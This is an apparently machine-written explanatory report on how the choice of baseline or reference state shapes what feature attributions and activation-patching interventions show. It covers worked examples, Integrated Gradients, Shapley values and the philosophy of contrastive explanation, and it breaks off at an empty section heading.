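# Baseline choice in interpretability: how the reference state defines what an attribution or intervention shows

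## Attributions, interventions and the reference states they use

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model produces the outputs it does, often by making comparisons. To measure how much one word of a prompt mattered, a researcher replaces the word and compares the model's outputs before and after. To find out what one internal part of the model does, she replaces that part's signal and reruns the rest. The replacement is called the baseline. Researchers have used black images, average loan applicants, zeroed signals and prompts with other people's names in them as baselines, and two researchers who choose different ones can get different answers about the same model.

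### The model and its parts

For this kind of comparison, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and returns one number, $f(x)$. Real models return many numbers, so the researcher has to choose how to get one number from them. An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, then converts the logits into probabilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that split one prediction into a score for each input, takes $f$ to be the logit of a single target class. A language model has one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Work on language models often uses the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one specific wrong answer, so anything that raises both logits by the same amount does not change it.

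The entries $x_i$ are the input features, such as pixels, tokens or an applicant's income. Researchers who study models' internal computations also use "feature" in a second sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that research, defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's internal state, often a direction, that is associated with a concept and affects the model's behaviour. Calling these structures "learned features" helps avoid confusion with input features.

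The internal state consists of activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, they have a regular layout. Each token first becomes a vector, its embedding. The embedding starts a running total, the residual stream, with one such total for every position in the text. Each layer then adds to the total twice. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions, and its MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

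$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer. The logits come from the final total. Since everything enters by addition, a researcher can take one term out of the sum, put another vector in its place and let the later layers run as usual. A part that allows this kind of replacement is a component. Heads and MLP layers are the usual choice, though some studies work with whole layers and others with single neurons, directions or learned features.

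### Attribution, intervention, ablation

Suppose a household's monthly electricity bill rises from £60 to £90. Assigning £25 of the rise to the heater and £5 to the oven is an attribution, which scores each part by how much it contributed to a chosen total. Turning the thermostat down to 17 degrees and reading the meter again is an intervention. Unplugging the heater is an ablation, an intervention meant to remove whatever the heater contributes.

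In a model, an intervention sets an input or an activation to a chosen value and reruns the rest of the computation. For a set of components $S$, its effect is

$$s_S(x) = f(x) - f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}),$$

where the second term is the output after the activations $\tilde h$ have taken the place of the real ones. The baseline is $\tilde h$. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually take it from a run on an altered prompt, a technique known as activation patching, and sometimes use zeros or an average instead.

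Attributions and interventions overlap. Occlusion, one of the oldest attribution methods for images, is a series of interventions in which a grey patch is moved across the picture and the fall in the score is recorded at each position. Other attribution methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature moves very slightly from its actual value, and don't remove anything. They are much faster because one backward pass through the network yields a score for every pixel.

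### What the baseline stands for

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that current architectures offer no way to remove a feature without retraining, so researchers simulate its absence with a value that is supposed to carry no information. That value has to come from the ordinary range of inputs. If black stands for missing, for example, the network receives the same number for a missing pixel as for a dark part of the photograph.

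Ancona and colleagues also use a small example to show what a baseline adds to a gradient. A model predicts capital after ten years from two investments: $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment adds nearly ten times as much to final capital as an extra dollar in the first. An investor who puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second ends with \$115,000, of which \$105,000 comes from the first investment and \$10,000 from the second (the paper prints \$1,000 for the second figure, which is inconsistent with its own total). These scores use a baseline of investing nothing, and they rank the first investment higher. If the baseline is instead \$95,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the scores for the same model and investor become \$5,250 and \$10,000, which ranks the second investment higher.

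A baseline can be a single state or a reference distribution, which is a probability distribution over inputs or activations from which the researcher draws baselines or takes an average. Sarpong and Commey list the common baselines for inputs: all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, and references specific to the data type, such as a blurred copy of an image or a paraphrase of a sentence.

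Some replacements create inputs that are off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. For example, suppose a lending model is given a 60-year-old applicant with 38 years of employment. Replacing her age with the average, 40, while leaving her other features unchanged implies that she started work at age two. Training did not constrain the model's output for such an input, so the comparison may reflect how the model extrapolates more than how it uses age. Replacing activations can cause the same problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing an activation with zeros can take a language model well outside its usual range.

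In this report, "baseline" means a reference state, but in machine learning it also commonly means a rival method or control that a new method ought to beat. Barez and colleagues use the second sense when they complain of "missing baselines" in interpretability papers, too few of which compare a new technique with random activations or with a plain study of single neurons. The same survey also uses "baseline loss" for a model's error after an ablation, which depends on a reference state. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) has a "zero baseline", the colour with which its attributions compare each image, and a "random baseline" made by shuffling pixels, which is apparently a control.

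### Baselines that no one chose

Many attribution methods have no setting for a baseline, but Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive method has a reference point, stated or not. A method is additive if its scores are meant to add up to the prediction or to a change in it. Their claim holds algebraically in the best-known cases.

Gradient times input is the simplest. The score for feature $i$ is $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, and no baseline appears in it. But extend a straight line from the actual input back to the all-zero input, using the gradient as its slope, and the result is $f(0) \approx f(x) - \sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Rearranged, as in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), this becomes

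$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the scores, so their sum estimates how much the output at $x$ differs from the output at the baseline, zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact. For a curved function it can be far off. With $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the gradient is 6 and the score is $3 \times 6 = 18$, but the actual difference is $f(3) - f(0) = 9$.

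Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also uses a zero reference, but it is harder to see. The calculation starts with the output score and splits it backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their weighted contributions. In the common version, ε-LRP, a small constant ε keeps the division numerically stable. Ancona and colleagues proved that the result of ε-LRP equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ replaces the slope of each neuron's nonlinearity $\sigma$ at its incoming value $z$. This ratio equals $(\sigma(z) - 0)/(z - 0)$, so if $\sigma(0) = 0$, it is the average slope of $\sigma$ between a reference input of zero and the neuron's actual input $z$.

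The ReLU passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its average slope and ordinary slope are equal. In a network that uses only ReLUs, ε-LRP therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input. A sigmoid has a value of one half at zero, so the ratio of its output to its input $z$ can become very large when $z$ is close to zero. In Ancona and colleagues' tests, ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoids.

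Not all of LRP can be read as using a zero baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* treats each propagation rule as a choice of reference point for each neuron, where that neuron's output is zero. Under some rules these points are not themselves zero, and they need not correspond to any single input. A researcher who chooses a rule therefore also chooses the references, perhaps without knowing it. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) finds a related problem in ODAM, a method for explaining object detectors. When applied to the detector DETR, ODAM implicitly compares the network's intermediate activations with an all-zero array of the same shape. No one can identify a clear and unique image that would produce that array, so the baseline cannot be viewed as an image.

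Ancona and colleagues call zero a reasonable, although arbitrary, baseline. If a network has no bias terms (constants added at each neuron) and its nonlinearities pass through the origin, an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero for every class, and they report that the output is often near zero even with biases. But what a zero input represents depends on how the data are scaled. In their own experiments on handwritten digits, the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1, so a zero pixel was a mid-grey that belonged to neither. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that adding a constant to all the inputs changes the attribution map from gradient times input, even when the network is adjusted so that its predictions stay the same. The argument from Ancona and colleagues is therefore a reason to check $f(0)$ for the model being studied, but it does not show that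 zero is neutral in general.

### A standard test case: who gets the flowers?

Much of the evidence about baselines inside language models comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). An example prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the right next word is "Mary". To predict it, a model has to use the fact that John's name has already appeared twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, performs the task. Their explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven groups. Researchers call such a subset of components, with the connections between them, a circuit when they claim that it carries out the task.

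The model is tiny by current standards, and a finding about it may not hold for larger ones. The task is still used because the answer is one token, the sentence templates vary in controlled ways, and the model makes enough mistakes to study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. The natural output to measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".

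Researchers often use ABC prompts as a baseline. Miller and colleagues describe these as the same sentence templates filled with three different names, chosen independently of the original ones, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The store, the flowers and the grammar stay the same, but no name occurs twice, so the sentence no longer singles out one person as the recipient. Researchers can replace activations from the John and Mary prompt with activations from an ABC prompt. The change in the logit difference then shows how much the model relied on the information that differed between the two prompts.

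In other families of methods, the user's choice of baseline is more visible. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Shapley values come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. Methods based on them average a feature's effect over many combinations of present and absent features, so they require values for the absent ones.

| Family | What it replaces or varies | Usual baseline |
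|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | Each input feature, by a vanishingly small amount | The actual input itself; no distant reference |
| Gradient times input, ε-LRP | Nothing openly | Zero, implied by the formula |
| Integrated Gradients | All input features together, in small steps | An input set by the user, often all zeros |
| Shapley-value methods | Many subsets of the input features | Values from a reference distribution, or one fixed input |
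| Occlusion | One feature or image patch at a time | Zero or a grey patch |
| Ablation | The activation of a component | Zeros, an average, or the activation from another input |
| Activation patching | The activation of a component | Its value in a run on a paired prompt |

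## Why the baseline is part of the claim

Attributions and interventions usually measure a difference between two outputs, so a claim based on either has to specify the baseline. The same applies to comparing electricity bills. A £90 bill is £30 more than a £60 bill and £20 less than a £110 one, so a household that asks how much the heater contributed to the difference has to say which other bill it means.

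For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, most attribution methods aim to give each feature a score $\phi_i$ such that

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Researchers call this property completeness. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) call it efficiency and regard it as part of the attribution problem, since the aim is to divide the whole difference among the features. If the baselines come from a reference distribution, the average output over that distribution replaces $f(x')$.

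The effect of an intervention is likewise the actual output minus the output after the replacement. In both cases, only the second term depends on the baseline. Changing the baseline therefore changes the quantity being measured, even if the model, input and method stay the same. Two results that use different baselines can disagree without either being wrong, and more careful measurement won't reconcile them.

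### A product of two features

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 for the input $(2, 3)$. One way to score the two features is the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. This method starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and measures how much each switch changes the output. Each feature's score is the average of its changes over the two possible orders.

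Suppose the baseline is $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. If $x_1$ goes first, the output rises from 1 to 2, and $x_2$ then takes it from 2 to 6. If $x_2$ goes first, the output rises from 1 to 3, and $x_1$ takes it from 3 to 6. So $x_1$ scores $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$ and $x_2$ scores $(4 + 2)/2 = 3$. The scores add up to 5, which is $6 - 1$. Other baselines give other scores:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to divide | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
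|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

All of them follow from

$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - x_1')\,\frac{x_2 + x_2'}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = (x_2 - x_2')\,\frac{x_1 + x_1'}{2}.$$

Depending on the baseline, $x_1$ matters as much as $x_2$, matters less, contributes nothing or lowers the output. The baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ both produce an output of zero, so the scores add up to 6 in both cases, but the individual scores differ. Reporting only the baseline's output is therefore not enough to identify the comparison.

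Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as Baseline Shapley in all four rows. The rate at which $x_1 x_2$ changes with $x_1$ is $x_2$, and $x_2$ moves steadily along the path from $x_2'$ to its actual value, so its average is $(x_2 + x_2')/2$. Baseline Shapley averages $x_2$ over the two endpoints only, which gives the same number. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree for a product of any number of features, and for differentiable models that add up separate functions of each feature. In this example, the differences between the rows can therefore only come from the baseline.

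Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients stop agreeing on slightly more complicated functions. Feng and colleagues also worked out the scores for a model containing $x_1 x_2^2$. For that term alone, with input $(2, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, their formulas give $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 9 and 9 under Baseline Shapley, but 6 and 12 under Integrated Gradients. Both pairs add up to 18. The methods differ because $x_2^2$ does not rise at a steady rate, so its average along the path is not the average of its endpoints. For such a model, a reader needs to know the method as well as the baseline.

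The product can also represent an intervention. Suppose a component's activation $x_1$ is 2 and the rest of the model multiplies it by 3. Replacing the activation with 0 lowers the output by 6, replacing it with 1 lowers the output by 3, and replacing it with 3 raises the output by 3. A researcher could correctly report that the component adds 6, adds 3 or subtracts 3, as long as she also reports the replacement value.

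### What a score of zero means

With the baseline $(2, 0)$, $x_1$ scores zero because it has the same value in the input and the baseline, so there is no change to credit. The model still depends on $x_1$, since it multiplies by it, and $x_2$ would have scored only 3 if $x_1$ had been 1 in both the input and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list it as an axiom, called missingness, that a feature whose value equals its baseline value scores zero.

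Both methods also give a score of zero to any feature the model never uses, whatever the baseline. But a feature the model does use can score zero too, because of missingness or because effects in opposite directions cancel out. With the baseline $(0, -3)$, switching $x_1$ from 0 to 2 lowers the output by 6 if $x_2$ is still at −3, and raises it by 6 if $x_2$ has already moved to 3. The average is zero, so $x_1$ gets the same score as a feature the model ignores, even though it has changed and has a large effect in both orders.

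So an attribution of zero supports only the claim that moving the feature from its baseline value to its actual value made no net difference, given how the method averages over the other features. If only one feature differs between the input and the baseline, there is nothing to average over, and a zero shows that the change did not affect the output. To argue that the model's output doesn't depend on the feature at all, a researcher has to vary it over many values and in many settings of the other features, because a single setting where the output changes would refute the claim.

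### Contrasts in explanation and causation

Everyday explanations have the same structure. Lipton notes in *Making a Difference* that the spark and the oxygen both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. If presence is 1 and absence is 0, the fire is the product of spark and oxygen. When the baseline is the same room a minute earlier, with oxygen but no spark, the spark scores 1 and the oxygen scores 0. If the fire instead broke out in a factory chamber that workers keep free of oxygen and where sparks fly all day, the natural baseline is a chamber with sparks but no oxygen, so the spark scores 0 and the oxygen scores 1.

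In Lipton's general view, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a difference between the two cases, meaning a cause of P with no counterpart in the case of Q. This is close to missingness, since whatever the two cases share cannot explain why their outcomes differ.

People who ask why something happened seldom state the alternative they have in mind. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued in *Norm Theory* (1986) that an event brings its own alternatives to mind, and that people more readily imagine replacing an unusual feature with the usual one than the reverse. This would explain why an attribution published without its baseline can seem complete. Readers supply a comparison that feels normal to them, and it may not be the one the researcher used. But the theory is about human judgement, so it gives no reason to think that the comparison people find natural is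 the right one for a neural network.

The philosophical idea that explanations involve contrasts owes much to Bas van Fraassen (1980), who proposed in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. In his account, a why-question consists of the fact to explain, a class of alternatives to it, and a relation that determines what counts as relevant to the answer. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* recounts his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which is ambiguous until the questioner supplies the alternatives. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) shows that the choice of alternatives can affect whether an explanation is true. Hunger may well explain why Adam ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but it probably doesn't explain why he ate the apple rather than the pear, since a pear would have fed him too.

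Adam's case involves alternatives to the effect, whereas a baseline is an alternative to the cause. Suppose the police arrested Susan because she stole a bicycle. Stealing the bicycle made a difference compared with buying it, but not compared with stealing a television, because the police would have arrested her for that too. Hitchcock notes in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* that philosophers had written at length about contrasts in causal claims and in explanations, with almost no exchange between the two literatures, and he proposes a single account of both.

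The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three ways to include contrasts in causation itself. The first, inspired by van Fraassen, adds an alternative effect, so $c$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$. The second, based on Hitchcock's work, adds an alternative cause, so $c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$. Jonathan Schaffer adds both, which makes causation a relation among four things. In the version that Weber and De Bal quote, Schaffer's alternatives are sets of events, so one actual cause can have many alternatives.

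A reference distribution is also a set of alternatives, and averaging over it can hide differences between their effects. If the replacement for the earlier component with an activation of 2 is drawn at random from 1 and 3, the effect is 3 in one case and −3 in the other. The average effect is zero, even though every replacement changed the output. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that contrastive causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternative causes relate in the right way to the alternative effects. By that standard, the average of zero does not support a causal claim about the whole set. Researchers can detect such cases by checking the spread of the individual effects as well as their mean.

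Not all philosophers accept the contrastive view. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that "why P?" and "why P rather than Q?" can and should be understood as equivalent. Gijsbers grants that the standard examples are intuitively appealing but describes how someone who rejects contrasts can deny that plain why-questions are too ambiguous to answer. The argument about baselines doesn't depend on this debate. Even if causation in general relates one cause to one effect, completeness and the intervention effect still involve a subtraction, and the researcher still chooses what to subtract.

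### Paris rather than Rome

The need to choose what an output is compared with is especially clear in language models, because each predicted word has tens of thousands of alternatives. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig introduced contrasts into attribution for these models by subtracting the score of a named alternative word from the score of the predicted word, then computing gradients or erasing input words as usual. In their tests, this identified the words that determine a grammatical choice better than explaining the predicted word alone did.

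Some invented numbers show why the subtraction matters. Suppose a model given "The capital of France is" has a logit of 12 for "Paris" and 7 for "Rome". Replacing "France" with "Italy" changes the logits to 8 and 11. Replacing "capital" with "president" instead changes them to 5 and 1.

If the output is the logit of "Paris" alone, "capital" seems to matter more than "France", because the logit falls by 7 when "president" replaces "capital" and by 4 when "Italy" replaces "France". If the output is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", "France" seems to matter more, because the difference falls from 5 to −3 when "Italy" replaces "France" but only from 5 to 4 when "president" replaces "capital". The word "capital" indicates that the answer is a city, which raises the logit of "Rome" nearly as much as that of "Paris".

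The complete finding, which has Schaffer's four parts, is that "France" rather than "Italy" led the model to favour "Paris" rather than "Rome". The number 8 has no clear meaning if the finding omits either "Italy" or "Rome".

### Is there a right baseline?

The baseline is hard to tune the way engineers tune a network's learning rate, because tuning needs a fixed target and changing the baseline changes the target. In Integrated Gradients, a researcher can tune the number of steps along the path, increasing it until the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. But the baseline determines what $f(x) - f(x')$ is. The scores for the baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 3)$ divide different totals, 6 and −3, so neither pair is a poor approximation of the other. A researcher can still look for the baseline that does best on some test of explanations, but many of these tests remove features and measure the effect,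 so they need replacement values too. Sarpong and Commey make this point about the popular insertion and deletion curves, which track a model's output as features are added or removed in order of their scores.

The uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value leaves the choice of baseline open, so it doesn't support the view that one baseline is correct for every purpose. The theorem proves that only one rule for dividing a total satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. But it takes as given what the model outputs for each subset of features, and that depends on how the researcher represents the absent ones. Sundararajan and Najmi found so many ways of doing this in the literature, with such different results, that they consider the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of any one of them. Their own Baseline Shapley also has a uniqueness proof, but the user still has to supply the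 baseline, which determines the difference in output to be divided.

A fixed rule such as "always use zero" does not define a single baseline, because the meaning of zero depends on how the data are scaled. If a model predicts ten ice cream sales for every degree Celsius, a baseline of zero gives temperature a score of 200 on a day of 20 degrees. If a programmer rewrites the same model for Fahrenheit, the score rises to about 378, because zero now means about −18 degrees Celsius. Sundararajan and Najmi include the condition that a feature's units and zero point should not affect its attribution. To satisfy it, the programmer has to convert the baseline from 0 to 32 when she converts the input, so she needs to know which temperature the baseline was meant to represent.

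The right baseline depends on the researcher's question, even when the argument for a canonical baseline rests on more than convenience. Optimal ablation, for example, replaces an activation with the constant that minimises the loss. That constant suits a researcher who wants to know how well the model could do without a component's information. If she wants to know which heads respond to a repeated name, a prompt without the repetition is a better baseline.

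The remaining view is that a researcher who changes the baseline is asking a different question. Sarpong and Commey state it most directly. They count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers don't state which baseline they used, or claim that an attribution is canonical when it depends on a setting they chose. Otherwise, Sarpong and Commey call it "the correct behaviour". Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, takes a similar position on causation. He doubts that there is one objective fact about whether "the causal relation" binds two events, because events can be connected in many ways, each of which is a matter of fact. Similarly, the scores for $(1, 1)$ and the scores for $(3, 3)$ are both facts about the product model.

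How scores change with the baseline can reveal something about the model. In the product example, changing the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 3)$ doubles the score of $x_1$ from 3 to 6, although the baseline value of $x_1$ itself stays the same. That can't happen in a model that only adds separate functions of its features, so the change is evidence that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. Sarpong and Commey therefore go too far when they add that disagreement between attributions made with different choices reflects those choices and not the model.

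### Does this excuse any result?

If every baseline corresponds to a legitimate question, it may seem that no attribution can be wrong. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a similar objection to van Fraassen's theory of explanation. They argued that the theory implies that "anything goes" unless it limits what counts as relevant. But adding limits, they argued, would force van Fraassen to accept something he wanted to avoid, that theories can have an objective merit besides fitting the observable facts.

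The objection is weaker against attributions, because a stated baseline makes a claim easier to refute. A report that both features score 3 relative to $(1, 1)$ is false, because the scores have to add up to 5. The model also limits what scores a researcher can get by trying different baselines. In the product example, the two scores are equal only if $2x_2' = 3x_1'$. Their sum is then $6 - 1.5\,(x_1')^2$, which is at most 6, so no baseline gives both features a score of 4.

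But those limits are loose. A researcher who wants $x_1$ to look harmful can choose a baseline with $x_1' = 3$, and one who wants it to look irrelevant can choose $x_1' = 2$. Either could report the baseline honestly and meet both of Sarpong and Commey's conditions. Disclosure lets readers see the comparison, but it doesn't show how many baselines the researcher tried first or whether the comparison answers the question her conclusion is about.

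A baseline can be fully disclosed and still not answer the question being asked. Suppose a lending model scores an applicant at 0.35, the bank lends at 0.5 and above, and the average score of all applicants is 0.38. Attributions measured against that average sum to −0.03. They may be accurate, but the applicant wants to know why she didn't score at least 0.5, and comparing her with people whom the bank would mostly also refuse doesn't explain that. She needs a baseline that the bank would have approved. Many applicants fit that description, and different ones will give different attributions, but the choice is much narrower than if any baseline were allowed.

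The third view therefore holds if we add one condition to Sarpong and Commey's two, that the baseline must fit the question the conclusion answers. This means accepting objective standards for baselines. Van Fraassen had reasons to resist such standards, but interpretability researchers have no reason to. Once an applicant has asked why the bank refused her, it is a matter of fact whether the bank would have approved the baseline application.

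### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply a related standard to research on the internals of language models. They want researchers to name the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly, and then check whether the evidence determines it. They sort claims by the evidence required, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The lowest rung concerns association, such as whether certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request. The middle rung concerns intervention, such as whether replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung concerns counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that it answered.

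Their notation for an intervention, $do(h := \tilde h)$, includes the replacement value, so an estimand on the middle rung is incomplete without a baseline. Joshi and colleagues apply this to the common claim that a circuit is a key mediator of some behaviour because ablating it changes what the model does. They say the evidence supports "an intervention effect for the chosen ablation" on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that the behaviour is located in that circuit alone. The caution is warranted because the choice of ablation can change which components researchers identify as the circuit.

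In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Some papers, for example, described activation patching results with terms such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The estimate is rough because few papers state their estimand, so Joshi and colleagues inferred the strength of each claim from its verb. They acknowledge that these verbs may only reflect the conventions of the field.

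Their account of necessity depends on the baseline more than they acknowledge. They class the statement that a component was necessary as a counterfactual, and they write it as a comparison between the actual output and the output with the component's activation set to zero. They add that answering it requires a model of what stays fixed. If a network always gives the same output for the same prompt, a researcher can make that comparison by rerunning the prompt with the activation set to zero. The rerun doesn't settle whether "without the component" should mean zero. If the component's activation is 5 on every prompt and later layers have adapted to that constant, setting it to zero could ruin the output even though the component carries no information about the prompt. Replacing the activation with its average, also 5, would change nothing. The component would then count as necessary relative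 to the zero baseline but not relative to the average.

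## Baseline inputs in Integrated Gradients

Much of the research on baseline choice concerns the attribution method Integrated Gradients, because it requires the user to supply a baseline input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a problem with plain gradients. A gradient describes the model only near the actual input, where the output has often stopped changing, a problem known as saturation. Their example is the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, whose output rises with $x$ until both reach 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based score would be too, even though the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$.

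### From the baseline to the input

Integrated Gradients gets round saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice the calculation has six steps:

1. Choose the baseline $x'$.
2. Draw a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and mark evenly spaced points on it. If the baseline is a black image, the points are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.
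3. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every feature at each point.
4. Average the gradients for each feature. This average approximates the integral.
5. Multiply the average by $x_i - x_i'$, the distance between the feature's actual value and its baseline value.
6. Add up the scores and compare the sum with $f(x) - f(x')$. If the two are too far apart, use more points.

For the saturating network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1, equal to the whole change in the output. If the average is taken over only five points, it is 0.4 and the score is 0.8, a fifth too low. With 101 points, the score is 0.99.

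The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ because of the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and integrating that rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of this total, although a machine translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Comparing the sum with the total detects only numerical error. As Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, completeness holds for any baseline, so the comparison cannot show whether the chosen baseline is sensible.

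The straight-line path from $x'$ to $x$ is also a choice. Other paths give scores with the same sum but divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line by appealing to symmetry, which requires equal scores for two features that play the same role in the model and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. They claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method with this property. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it offers new sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. Like the uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value, these results do not determine which baseline to use.

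### The original advice

Sundararajan and colleagues reason that people blame an outcome on a cause by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. They use a baseline to represent the cause's absence and set two conditions for it.

The model should give the baseline a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself and a reader can interpret them without considering the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that, in a chemistry model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, pairs of bonded atoms contribute 46 per cent of the prediction score. If the baseline score were far from zero, the attributions would not add up to the prediction score, and such percentages would mislead.

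The baseline should also contain no signal, which a low score doesn't guarantee. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that a classifier's score for "elephant" is zero. This image would meet the low-score condition as a baseline for an elephant photograph, but the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a black image for object recognition. Random noise also contains no objects, but they say black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

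For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends replacing every embedding with zeros, while acknowledging that this isn't a valid input because it corresponds to no text. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. This argument concerns what the network treats as unimportant, and doesn't show that the network behaves sensibly on an input absent from its training data.

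In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) still describe a baseline as an uninformative input, such as a black image, to which the model gives a near-zero score.

### Features that match the baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by $x_i - x_i'$, the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. A feature that matches its baseline value therefore counts as missing and gets zero attribution, however large its average gradient is.

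Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose a patient's record shows a blood sugar of 0, and a doctor runs Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline to find out why the model rates the patient as high-risk. Blood sugar receives an attribution of zero because the patient and the baseline have the same value, even though a level of 0 would be fatal. The mistake was to treat 0 as "no information" when in this model it indicates high risk.

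In a photograph of a killer whale, a black baseline gives the black parts of the whale no credit, even if the network uses them to recognise the animal. Nearly black pixels get little credit unless their gradients are large. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.02 needs an average gradient 45 times as large as a pixel at 0.9 to get the same score. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2025) shows examples from altered photographs in which Integrated Gradients with a black baseline misses the hull of a boat and the dark top of a boot.

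The way the scores are displayed can also hide dark pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues drew their maps by multiplying the original photograph by the scores, so a black pixel stays black whatever its score. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez object in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions* that this also makes the map look like the photograph, so viewers may mistake an object's outline for a result of the attribution.

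Some descriptions of the method imply that this blindness cannot occur. Salek and Enguehard write that its sensitivity axiom gives a non-zero score to every feature the model depends on. The 2017 axiom is much weaker. When the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the model's outputs differ, it requires a non-zero score for that feature only. The blood sugar case satisfies the axiom as published but contradicts the stronger version.

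### Other ways to represent absence in an image

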